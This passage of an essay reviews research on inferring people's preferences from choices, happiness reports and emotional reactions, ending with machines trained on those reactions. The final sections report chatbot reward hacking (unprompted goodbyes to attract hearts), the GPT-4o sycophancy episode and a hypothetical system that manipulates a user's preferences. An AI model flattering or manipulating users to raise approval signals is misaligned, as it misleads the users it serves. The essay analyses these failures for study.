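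This method separates a reward function from a planner without using emotions. It works because most people will accept the assumption about money, and because the person's false belief about coins carries over from money to fruit. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that a fully rational person could make the same bets if they enjoyed betting on tails after a run of heads. They prefer to explain the bets as a mistake because that explanation is general and predicts in advance what people will do. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this preference a normative assumption, though few people would object to it.

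### What happiness data add

Measures of happiness help make a comparison that choices cannot. If we trust the measure, and the person is happier when only the apple is available than when they can choose and take the candy, then offering only the apple is better for them. But we still don't know whether taking the candy was a mistake. The person might have been happier choosing the apple, or the temptation might have spoiled the apple too. To find out, we would need to know how happy they would have been choosing the apple with the candy in front of them, but they never made that choice.

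Kőszegi and Rabin think policymakers often don't need to know whether a choice is a mistake. Someone deciding whether to tax tobacco needs to know whether people are happier with the tax or without it. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study which found that people likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. Smoking could be a mistake, or people who rationally give in to temptation could prefer not to face it, and the case for the tax is the same either way. This is a fair answer for a government choosing between policies, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether smokers' choices show what they value.

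Smokers and non-smokers facing the same options made different choices, which suggests that they want different things. Evidence that non-smokers are happier would therefore not show that smokers would be happier if they stopped. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend comparing the happiness of everyone who faces one set of options with that of everyone who faces another.

### When choosing brings guilt or pride

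Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, try to measure how choosing itself affects people. They start with an example like Kőszegi and Rabin's, in which Norma must divide money between herself and a friend. She always divides it equally because she would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing. Yet she wishes someone else would make the decision and give her everything. She would turn down an offer to arrange this, because accepting would make her responsible for the result.

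The researchers first ask people what mental states they expect from each option, such as satisfaction with the money or guilt. They then use people's choices to estimate how much weight each state carries, and apply these weights to situations that people did not choose.

Suppose Norma expects 10 points of satisfaction and 6 points of guilt from taking all the money, and 5 points of satisfaction and no guilt from splitting it equally. If each point of guilt cancels one point of satisfaction, taking everything is worth 4 to her and the split is worth 5, so she splits the money. If someone else gives her everything, she feels no guilt and the result is worth 10. Her feelings show that she would prefer to have everything if she did not have to make the choice, even though she never chooses it herself.

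Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment in which some participants divided money themselves and a computer divided it in other cases. Participants were better off with any given division when the computer chose it, and the difference was larger for unequal divisions. Knowing that they could have had more money also made them worse off. An economist who looked only at choices would therefore overestimate how much people benefit from a fairer division, and might even wrongly conclude that they would like a computer to assign it.

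Researchers sometimes measure how much people dislike a decision by how much they would pay to avoid it. Offering people this option did not solve the problem, because the chance to share and the chance to opt out each made the other less attractive, so the payment measured a mixture of the two effects.

The method depends on people reporting their expected feelings accurately and weighing them correctly when they choose. If Norma gave guilt too much weight by mistake, the observer would take that weight to be her preference. The negation symmetry also remains, because if she were anti-rational, the same choices would imply a negative weight on satisfaction and a positive one on guilt. Emotions here explain what a choice was about, but the observer still has to trust the choice to learn how much each emotion matters.

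### People do not always choose what they expect to make them happiest

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, we would not need separate weights for satisfaction, guilt and other emotions. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* with 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair was a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only six.

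Answers about choice and happiness agreed 83 percent of the time, but the disagreements followed a pattern. Among the students, 23 percent said they would take the better-paid job even though the one with more sleep would make them happier, while only 1 percent said the opposite. In all seven scenarios that involved giving up money for something else, people favoured the money more often when asked what they would choose than when asked what would make them happier.

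The gap was smallest for trivial decisions and larger for some important ones. When students compared an apple with an orange, only 5 percent of those who expected one to make them happier would have chosen the other. When they compared a career they were passionate about with a more practical one, 35 percent expected to be happier with the first but would have chosen the second.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how the options would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Expected happiness predicted choice better than all eleven together, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped predict it. For the choice between careers, adding the eleven to expected happiness raised the explained share of variation in choices from 24 to 37 percent.

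If expected happiness were the measure of value, every one of these exceptions would be a mistake. Only 7 percent of the students said that any such answers they had given were a mistake, although 23 percent thought they would regret them. Some psychologists interpret similar results as mistakes, arguing that people pay too much attention to things like money that seem rational to care about. The students' judgment can't settle this, but it makes it hard to assume that people value only happiness.

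The figure of 83 percent also needs care. Both answers were predictions about imaginary situations, so the study cannot show whether people would have felt as they expected. Some of the agreement may be artificial, since 20 percent of the students said they had tried to make their answers consistent. But some people may have answered differently because they assumed that two questions called for two answers. When different people answered each question, the average difference between choice and happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. Even at face value, the figure could mean that choices were always right and happiness predictions were right 83 percent of the time, the reverse, or that both were right about 91 percent of the time.

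### What the scale itself leaves open

Using happiness to judge choices also requires comparing happiness between groups. Most surveys offer a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 60 percent of people who were free to choose A or B say they are happy, compared with 50 percent of people who could have only B. If every happy person has a happiness of 1 and every unhappy person −1, the average is 0.2 for the people who could choose and 0 for the B-only group. But if the happy people in the B-only group have a happiness of 3, that group's average rises to 1, even though everyone gives the same survey answers.

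With only two possible answers, we could be certain which group was happier only if everyone in one group said they were happy and everyone in the other said they were unhappy. Researchers normally get round this by assuming that happiness follows a particular distribution, such as the bell curve. Bond and Lang found that the choice of distribution can determine the result, including whether men have become happier relative to women. A companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, re-examined nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, disability and unemployment, and found that none held without such an assumption. Bond and Lang's tests also consistently suggested that different groups do not use the answers in the same way.

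Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, propose recording how quickly people answer. Someone who is delighted with their life should say "happy" faster than someone who is barely content. In the example above, people with a happiness of 3 should answer faster than those with a happiness of 1. If the group that was free to choose gave at least as many "happy" answers and no more "unhappy" ones within every time limit, we could conclude that it was happier on average, without assuming a bell curve.

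Liu and Netzer tested the link between response speed and strength of feeling in an online survey of about 8,000 people. After each answer, they asked a follow-up question, such as whether someone who had said "rather happy" was very or only moderately happy. People who gave the more extreme reply had answered the first question faster on average in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 25. The method could then rank groups by their satisfaction with work and social life in every comparison, but by overall happiness only in some. It never worked when the survey offered three answers, because people in the middle category may hesitate when they are close to either of the other two.

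This method replaces an assumption about how happiness is distributed with one about what a fast answer means. In its basic form, it assumes that everyone draws the line between "happy" and "unhappy" at the same level and slows down in the same way as they approach it. Liu and Netzer show that they can relax these requirements considerably, for example by allowing random differences in speed, and they adjusted for how quickly each person answered a simple question about marital status. They tested the assumption against other survey answers, which is sensible but still relies on people answering sincerely.

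Other researchers have used the same idea to measure how strongly people prefer what they choose, treating a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference. Used to weigh a choice against a regret, this measure would favor a quick, firm regret over a hesitant choice. But it can mislead, because people also choose quickly out of habit. The customer who meant to order coffee and asked for tea without thinking would have answered the waiter at once, so the mistake would look like a strong preference.

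Each approach that uses feelings to interpret or judge choices has to take something as accurate before it can assess anything else:

| Approach | What it takes as accurate | What it makes of a choice that conflicts with a feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | Choices, with satisfaction that doesn't depend on the menu | Ignores the feeling |
| Stated regret | What people say they regret | The choice was a mistake |
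| Three signals | Unrelated errors, and choices that are right more often than not | Depends on the estimated reliabilities |
| Anchor variable | One signal, and a map of how the others influence each other | Depends on how reliable the anchor makes each signal |
| Hindsight ratings | Judgements made after the outcome | The person expected the wrong outcome |
| Bets that reveal beliefs | The value of money, whatever the coin shows | Uses no feelings, and finds mistakes in beliefs |
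| Happiness in different situations | The happiness measure | Ranks the situations without deciding whether the choice was a mistake |
| Weighted mental states | Expected feelings, and the weight people give them when choosing | The person may prefer not to have to choose |
| Response times | Faster answers as a sign of stronger feelings | Compares the happiness of groups, but does not judge individual choices |

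## How people infer preferences from emotional expressions

Whichever signal an observer trusts, someone first has to infer what a feeling indicates about the person's values. People make these inferences constantly, and Armstrong's argument from shared judgement relies on them, so it matters how people make them and what they assume.

### From goals to feelings and back

Most research on the question starts from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion arises from how a person judges an event against their own goals. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, give the example of Sally, who judges that a job offer will further her career and feels happy. In a gambling experiment, they found that people judged a gambler's feelings by both the amount won and how it compared with the expected amount, which was the gamble's average payout.

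Reverse appraisal is the same reasoning run backwards. An observer sees the event and the reaction, and works out what the person must have wanted or believed. Ong and colleagues describe it as Bayesian inference. If o is the outcome, x the expression, e the emotion behind it and b the person's beliefs, then

P(R, b | x, o) ∝ P(R, b) × Σ P(x | e) × P(e | R, b, o)

where the sum runs over every emotion the person might be feeling. The last term is the appraisal, which gives the chance of each emotion in someone with those values and beliefs. The term before it gives the chance that the emotion produces that expression. Together they make up the response link.

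Suppose the café customer has been served tea, and the observer starts with even odds on whether they prefer tea or coffee. A coffee-lover has a 90 percent chance of being displeased with tea. A tea-lover has a 20 percent chance, since the tea may be bad. Displeased people grimace 60 percent of the time and pleased people 10 percent. A coffee-lover then grimaces with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a tea-lover with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. After a grimace, the observer should be 73 percent sure that the customer prefers coffee.

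Reverse appraisal can also reveal mistakes. Ong and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which participants read about someone who puts a white powder in a colleague's coffee. The colleague lives or dies, and the person reacts. Participants then judged whether the person thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether they wanted to harm the colleague. A Bayesian model closely tracked these judgments. If the colleague dies and the person looks surprised, the natural conclusion is that they thought the powder was sugar and meant no harm, although the action alone would fit a murder just as well.

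Here emotions helped participants separate what someone values from a false belief that misled them. But participants could do this only because they already took surprise as a sign that the person had expected something else. According to Ong and colleagues, even infants and toddlers understand that a happy reaction means a satisfied desire and a sad one means a frustrated goal. Ong and colleagues also warn that such rules are the observer's beliefs about emotion and may not match how emotions work.

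Using the rules does not require empathy. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2022) points out that someone can read a partner's face unemotionally, as information about whether the partner will cooperate. A machine with the same rules could therefore make the same inference.

### What a graded reaction reveals

One expression can fit several sets of values, even when the observer knows the rules linking values to expressions. Suppose someone smiles when they and a stranger each receive an apple. They may value their own apple at 1 and care nothing for the stranger, or they may value each of the two apples at 0.5. The outcome is worth 1 to them in both cases. The observer could tell the cases apart by giving an apple only to the person who smiled, which would be worth 1 to them in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

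*Disentangling Social and Material Preferences from Emotional Expressions* tested how well people solve this problem. It used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide several kinds of resource and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. The 323 participants watched agents react to different allocations with emotions of varying intensity, then inferred which resources the agents valued (their material preferences) and how the agents weighed their own share against the other player's (their social preferences).

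Participants inferred material preferences better than social preferences. They judged material preferences more accurately when the reactions they saw better distinguished one preference from another, as we would expect of someone who uses the evidence sensibly. Their estimates of social preferences matched a Bayesian model's predictions only weakly and clustered near the middle of the scale.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the clustering. Participants may have had strong prior beliefs about how selfish people are, which a few smiles could not shift, or the way the experiment measured their answers may have pulled those answers towards the middle. If strong priors are the reason, observers who seem to read someone's values from their face are partly relying on what they already assumed. They may still be right about most people, who may be moderately selfish, but they would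 misjudge someone unusually generous.

Observers can also use prior beliefs to infer preferences. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having met the cousin. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. On his account, people value many things because they expect them to lead to something else they value, so an observer who knows a few basic values can infer many more. This would help with outcomes the person has never had any feelings about, but it does not explain how to find the basic values.

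### Combining faces with actions

In everyday life, people usually see both what someone does and how they react. In *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025) modelled how observers might combine the two in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in this game gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

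The model describes a player's values with a single angle, θ, called their social value orientation. An outcome is worth

U = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

At 0 degrees, a player cares only about their own payoff, and at 45 degrees they care equally about both players' payoffs. The observer starts with a prior over the angle and updates it twice in each round, once for the player's decision and once for their expression. In the model, players tend to choose the option whose possible outcomes they value more. The more they value mutual cooperation or exploiting the other player, the more likely they are to show joy after that outcome and the less likely to show regret.

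Terada and colleagues compared the model with data from 711 people who had played 20 rounds against a counterpart with scripted facial expressions. Before the game, participants learned that the counterpart had a good, bad or unknown reputation. The counterpart then played generously or extortionately. A cooperative counterpart showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant, while a competitive one showed the reverse. Other counterparts kept a neutral face.

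The model's estimates changed with both cues. Cooperative expressions made an extortionate counterpart seem more concerned for the other player, and competitive expressions made a generous one seem more selfish. The estimates were more spread out when the counterpart's face was neutral. In one game, the counterpart defected in the fourth round and then showed regret, and the model's estimate of its concern for the other player rose. The expression outweighed the action, which is similar to how Armstrong wants to use regret as a sign that an action was a mistake.

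Participants' own judgements matched the model less closely. The model's estimate of the counterpart's angle correlated at 0.36 with participants' final rating of the counterpart's reputation, and its estimate of the chance of cooperation in the last round correlated at 0.42 with their expectations. These correlations correspond to 13 and 18 percent of the variation in people's answers. Terada and colleagues did not report how well the model would do with only decisions or only expressions, so the correlations cannot show how much each cue contributed to the fit.

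Participants attributed values to the counterpart, but it was following a script, so they could not have been right about its values in any deeper sense. The experiment is good evidence that people use facial expressions to predict cooperation, but because the expressions were scripted, it cannot show whether real ones reveal what people want.

### Predicting how a game-show player will feel

The most detailed model of these inferences concerns *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled how observers predict what a player will feel when the choices are revealed. Reverse appraisal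 needs a model of this kind to work backwards from a player's emotional expression to their preferences.

**Inferring values from the choice.** The model gives each player three basic weights between 0 and 1, which measure how much the player cares about money, about not ending up ahead of the other player, and about not ending up behind. Three more weights measure how much the player cares what the audience will conclude about those values. The player also has a belief about what the opponent will do. The model calculates the chance of each action from its expected value, using the same formula as Jeon and colleagues, with λ as the rationality level. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the weights and the belief from the observed choice.

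This simplified example leaves out reputation and measures money as a share of the pot. Suppose Arthur's weights are 0.8 for money, 0.6 for not ending up ahead and 0.5 for not ending up behind, and he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that his opponent Bella will split. Splitting is worth 0.4 to him if Bella splits and −0.5 if she steals, so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.22. Stealing is worth 0.2 if she splits and nothing if she steals, so its expected value is 0.16. Arthur will therefore probably split. An observer who sees only the split has to consider every combination of weights and beliefs that could have led to it.

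**Appraising the outcome.** The model next calculates how the player would judge the result, based on what they got and how it compares with what they expected, what they would have got by choosing differently, and what they would have got if the opponent had chosen differently. If Bella steals, Arthur ends up with −0.5, which is 0.72 less than he expected. He would have had 0 if he had stolen too, and 0.4 if she had split.

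**Predicting emotions.** Finally, the model converts 19 such appraisals into predictions for 20 emotions, including envy, guilt, regret and joy. To get the conversion rules, Houlihan and colleagues showed 554 people the choices and pot sizes from various games, asked what the players would feel, and fitted the rules to the answers.

Houlihan and colleagues then tested the model against the predictions of 1,512 other people, who also saw a photograph and a short description of each player, such as "Software engineer at Google". They measured the fit on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. They also tested a version of the model that inferred nothing from the player's choice and another in which players cared only about money.

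| Version | Fit to all predicted emotions | Fit to differences between individual players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inferring values from the choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The first column shows that the outcome explains much of what observers predict. The second column is better evidence that observers think about a player's values, because the simpler versions barely predict how the feelings observers expect differ between players in the same position. Observers also expected someone who split the pot to be about as happy as someone who stole all of it, which would make little sense if they thought players cared only about money.

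Houlihan and colleagues say they tested how people think emotions work, not whether people are right. They did not compare the predictions with the players' real feelings. Some of the observers' agreement also came from stereotypes. Observers thought a software engineer who split the pot cared more about not being taken advantage of than a city councillor who did the same, and they expected the engineer to feel more envy if the opponent stole. Their only evidence for the difference was a photograph and a job title.

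### One feeling, many faces

These experiments make the observer's task easier than it usually is, because participants either read what someone felt or saw expressions that researchers had chosen for their clear meaning. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that intense pleasure and intense distress can produce similar expressions, and that people from different cultures read the same face differently. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, describes the difficulties of inferring emotion from facial movements. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) cites that review as evidence of a growing consensus that rigid emotion categories do not fit facial movements.

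A grimace doesn't show which drink a café customer prefers if they also screw up their face to savour a strong taste. Learning how a particular person reacts could help. Keskin and colleagues had 66 people negotiate with a humanoid robot that adjusted its demands according to their facial expressions. The robot used a general face-reading program in one session and a program that adapted to the participant in another. With the adaptive program, the robot got better deals for itself and participants made more concessions, but this does not show that it understood their feelings better. The researchers had programmed the robot in advance to hold firm when a participant's expression became more positive and give ground when it became more negative, and a robot can benefit from such a rule without knowing what the other person values.

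People usually settle what an ambiguous face means by looking at the situation. Ong and colleagues give a formula for combining the two:

P(e | o, x) ∝ P(e | o) × P(e | x) / P(e)

Suppose a friend has lost their job but is smiling. If happiness and sadness are equally common, 10 percent of people who lose a job are happy, and 80 percent of people who smile are happy, then combining the two cues with Bayes' rule gives the friend a 31 percent chance of being happy. Ong and colleagues found that this rule accurately predicted people's judgements of gamblers' emotions. People may not combine the cues this way in general, since *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that the use of both cues differs between emotions and between individuals.

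Using the situation to interpret a face can also make the inference circular. If a lottery winner bursts into tears, observers will say these are tears of joy because they assume that people want money. If they then cite the joy as evidence that the winner wanted money, they have counted their assumption twice. The tears would be just as likely if the winner had dreaded becoming rich, so they are not evidence either way. The full formula for reverse appraisal avoids this error because it includes every emotion that could have caused the tears, but someone who just sees joy may not notice that they assumed anything.

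### The same predictions from the opposite values

Even if observers read every face correctly, these models would fit their judgements equally well with all the values reversed. In Terada and colleagues' model, a player at 45 degrees wants both players to do well, and a player at 225 degrees wants both to do badly. If mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points, it is worth 7.1 to the first player and −7.1 to the second. The model multiplies these values by a positive number, κ, before using them to predict decisions or expressions. If we keep κ the same size but make it negative for the second player, the two minus signs cancel and the model makes the same predictions for both players.

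In the reversed model, the second player cooperates by mistake and smiles because the result is disappointing. If we also reverse the observer's prior, this model predicts the same chance of cooperation as the original in every round, so its correlation with participants' expectations would still be 0.42.

Houlihan and colleagues' model also has a reversed version, in which the value of every outcome is reversed and λ is negative. Arthur still splits, but when Bella steals, the result is 0.72 better than he expected instead of 0.72 worse. But the conversion rules are fitted to observers' answers, so refitting them would produce rules in which pleasant surprises cause devastation. The predicted emotions, and the fit of 0.854, would be the same. De Font-Reaulx's links between values do not rule out the reversed version either, because someone who wanted to catch flu would disvalue a vaccine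 for the same reason that others value it.

Houlihan and colleagues exclude the reversed version by keeping the basic weights between 0 and 1 and λ positive. This is reasonable because they are modelling what observers think, and observers think that players want money and usually try to get it. Observers were asked to rate how much each player valued money, but the scale did not allow for a player who wanted to lose it. Asking the players how they felt would test whether observers predict emotions accurately, but it would not exclude the reversed version, which predicts the same answers.

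These experiments therefore support the premise of Armstrong's argument, that people share a model of how values lead to choices and feelings, but they do not show that the model is true. A realist would still consider the main question open. Armstrong would count a good description of the shared model as progress, but he would still have to decide which parts of it to keep, including whether to keep the part that leads people to expect more envy from a software engineer than from a city councillor.

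## Machines trained on emotional reactions

Engineers who train machines on facial expressions can test how real faces relate to what people want, whereas Houlihan and colleagues studied what observers expect people to feel. The engineers can do this by giving people a reason to want a particular outcome. For example, they can pay a viewer $6 whenever a taxi picks up a passenger, assume that the viewer wants passengers picked up, and film how the viewer's face responds.

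### A taxi that pays its audience

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues asked 17 people, mostly computer science students, to watch a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and gained or lost chips as it drove. They later exchanged the chips for a gift card. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so they had no reason to try to teach the taxi anything. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave participants many events to react to.

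The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from a short video clip of the viewer's face and head, which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. Because the network received no information about the game, the researchers could reuse it on other tasks. There are six ways to match three rewards to three kinds of object. After each event, the researchers used the network's prediction to update the probability of each matching, and at the end of a session they chose the most probable one.

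Cui and colleagues scored each answer with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the exact reverse and 0 on average for guessing. They tested the network in three ways:

- **Same people, same task.** On sessions left out of the training data, the rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024).
- **New people, same task.** Ten friends of the researchers watched at home while the network read their faces and steered the taxi live. The taxi did better than a random driver in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the network ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best driving.
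- **Same people, new task.** Fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm sort rubbish, earning $2 for each can it recycled and losing $1 for anything else. The network ranked eight arm movements by how positive people looked on average, with a τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034).

The task was hard for people too. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised as coloured squares and tried to rank the rewards. Their average τ was 0.21, and only one did significantly better than chance.

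The network also learned a different link between reactions and events than a designer might have written down. Smiles were common but did not strongly indicate either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. Nods and frowns were more informative. People reacted similarly to a $1 loss and a $5 loss, so their faces showed that something bad had happened much better than they showed how bad it was. When the researchers started the network with a strong false belief, the hardest to correct was one that swapped roadblocks and parked cars, which was harder to correct than a complete reversal of the true order.

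The researchers knew the reward for every event, which matters for the dispute about emotions because they could fit the link between rewards and reactions to data instead of assuming it. If people had frowned when they were pleased, the network would have learned that pattern.

They still had to make a normative assumption, that participants wanted the money. Without it, the negation symmetry returns, because the same network would have fitted the same faces if participants had hated being paid. This is much safer than an assumption about smiles, and Kőszegi and Rabin made a similar assumption about bets on coins. It can still fail in small ways, since someone might find a crash funny enough to be worth a dollar.

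A fitted link between reactions and reward is useful only if it also holds where nobody knows the reward. The live test gives some evidence that the link holds for new people. But the ten friends were unpaid, so their faces may have shown how well the taxi was doing by the rules of the game rather than what they wanted for themselves. People often react to the success or failure of goals they don't share, as when they worry about the thieves in a heist film.

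### Where later systems get their labels

Several later systems have used something other than payment as ground truth. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, filmed 25 people with a neck-worn camera as they watched short videos of people failing, robots failing or nothing going wrong. Their network detected whether someone was reacting to a failure with 65.8 percent accuracy for people not in its training data, compared with about 58 percent for always answering "no failure". After training on 5 percent of a person's own data, the network reached 84.7 percent for that person, but the researchers chose that 5 percent at random from the same recordings as the test data, so the two may have been very similar.

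The labels here came from the choice of video. Someone who laughs when a robot footballer falls over is reacting to a failure but may be enjoying it. The network can therefore detect the failure correctly without detecting whether the viewer minded it.

In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) report a higher accuracy of 93.5 percent for 26 people talking to a robot that failed three times. They trained and tested a separate network on each person, and did not test any of the networks on someone new. They also labelled everything before the first failure as "no error" and everything after it as "error", so a network could have scored well by detecting that people slouch as a session goes on. Accuracy fell to 74 percent when they trained the networks on reactions to the first failure and tested them on reactions to the later ones.

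*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether neural networks could tell from people's faces if they thought a robot had made a mistake. Forty people each had six conversations with a robot that explained recipes and sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, they pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, and these answers served as the labels. The best network scored 0.48 at predicting them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network of the same design scored 0.78 on clips of people who looked obviously confused, so the method could work when facial expressions were clear.

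Human raters did no better. Seventeen people watched 20 silent clips from the conversations and were right 56 percent of the time. Answering "no mistake" every time would have been right 70 percent of the time. Users had noticed the mistakes, since they pressed the button, but they often did not show it on their faces. The button may have made facial reactions unnecessary, and the robot never responded to them.

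| Study | Where the labels came from | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Money the taxi earned for the viewer | 17 | Ranked rewards better than chance |
| Parreira and colleagues | Which video was playing | 25 | 65.8% accuracy on new people |
| Liu and colleagues | When the robot made its errors | 26 | 93.5% on the same person, untested on new people |
| Janssens and colleagues | The user's own button press | 40 | No better than chance |

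The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but Janssens and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about using a fitted link in everyday life. A machine that treated a calm face as approval would have recorded approval for many of the exchanges that its users had just marked as mistakes.

### Training a chatbot to be loved

Companies that run chatbots have far more reactions than any laboratory, but usually no independent record of what their users want. Meta's chatbot lets people put a heart, called a love reaction, on a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million examples to predict which responses would receive a heart. They describe the hearts as a proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to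 still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

The model predicted reactions very well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to attract hearts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts each version received from real users.

They then used the model's score as part of the reward for training new versions. The score had a weight of 0.1 for one version and 0.3 for another, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

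| Weight on love | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain in hearts was real but small in absolute terms. Initially, about 100 in every 100,000 messages received a heart, and the larger gain raised this to 128. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

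The model also started saying goodbye at odd moments. People often use a heart to end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, raising a score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what its designers intended.

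Other developers have tried to choose or construct the signal more carefully. *WildReward* (2026) learns from the messages that users send after a response, using written rules for which ones count as satisfaction. If a user's reaction is unclear, the rules allow the label to be based on the quality of the response, so someone else's judgement replaces the user's. *RLVER* (2025) trains a chatbot on the emotion score of a simulated user. Its designers know exactly how the simulated user's reactions are produced because they built it, but they have to assume that real people react the same way.

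### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

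The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the shift worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about reactions than Meta's experiment, which varied only the weight on love.

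Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show whether the model has become too good at getting users to like it. OpenAI later wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

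In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This fits the evidence that hindsight ratings can be more accurate than immediate ones. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict from individual responses.

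### Why a good signal goes bad

It may seem odd that a model could predict hearts with a correlation of 0.95 and still teach a chatbot to say goodbye to gibberish. A simple invented model shows how this can happen. Suppose a user's reaction to a chatbot is the sum of how useful and how flattering it is:

reaction = usefulness + flattery

Suppose also that existing chatbots vary a lot in usefulness (standard deviation 1) but little in flattery (standard deviation 0.2). If the two are unrelated, the correlation between reaction and usefulness is 1/√(1 + 0.2²), or 0.98. Anyone comparing these chatbots would conclude that reactions are an excellent measure of usefulness.

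Suppose a round of training can either make a chatbot more useful by 1, or make it more flattering by 3 and less useful by 1. The first option raises the reaction by 1 and the second raises it by 2. Training for reactions therefore selects the second, which leaves users worse off even though nothing about them has changed. Reactions had correlated highly with usefulness only because earlier chatbots barely varied in flattery. Training for reactions rewards flattery, so it tends to push flattery beyond the range in the earlier data.

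The response link still holds in the sense that a higher value produces a stronger signal if everything else stays the same. An observer can often rely on everything else staying the same, but a system that benefits from the signal has an incentive to change it. Putting more weight on the signal strengthens that incentive. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a robot controller rewarded partly through observers' brain responses. The controller succeeded 22 percent of the time without that reward, 37 percent at a moderate weight and 14 percent at the highest weight, although results varied widely.

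### Two ways to reduce regret

Armstrong and Mindermann proposed treating regret as information about values, but warned that nobody would want the machine to become "a shame or regret minimiser, or a positive speech maximiser". Han and colleagues' chatbot is close to a positive speech maximiser. Their result supports the warning, although they told the chatbot to seek approval, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann wanted a machine to learn from regret. Minimising regret does not always go wrong. The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on hindsight ratings reduced regret by recommending better products, but it could not control what customers found out afterwards.

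A waiter who wanted to minimise regret in the café could keep the superb coffee out of sight, which would reduce the customer's regret but not their performance loss. If the waiter then took the lack of regret as proof that the customer preferred tea, he would be misreading it. The farewells and much of the flattery are failures of this kind, because the machine produces the reaction without what it used to indicate, while the user's values stay the same.

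The waiter could also change the customer. Enough praise for tea drinkers might persuade the customer that tea is better, or make them so dependent on the waiter's approval that they stop asking themselves what they like. The customer would then be sincerely content, and a perfect reading of their feelings would not reveal a problem. In this second failure, the signal improves because the person has been changed, and a more accurate response link does not prevent that.

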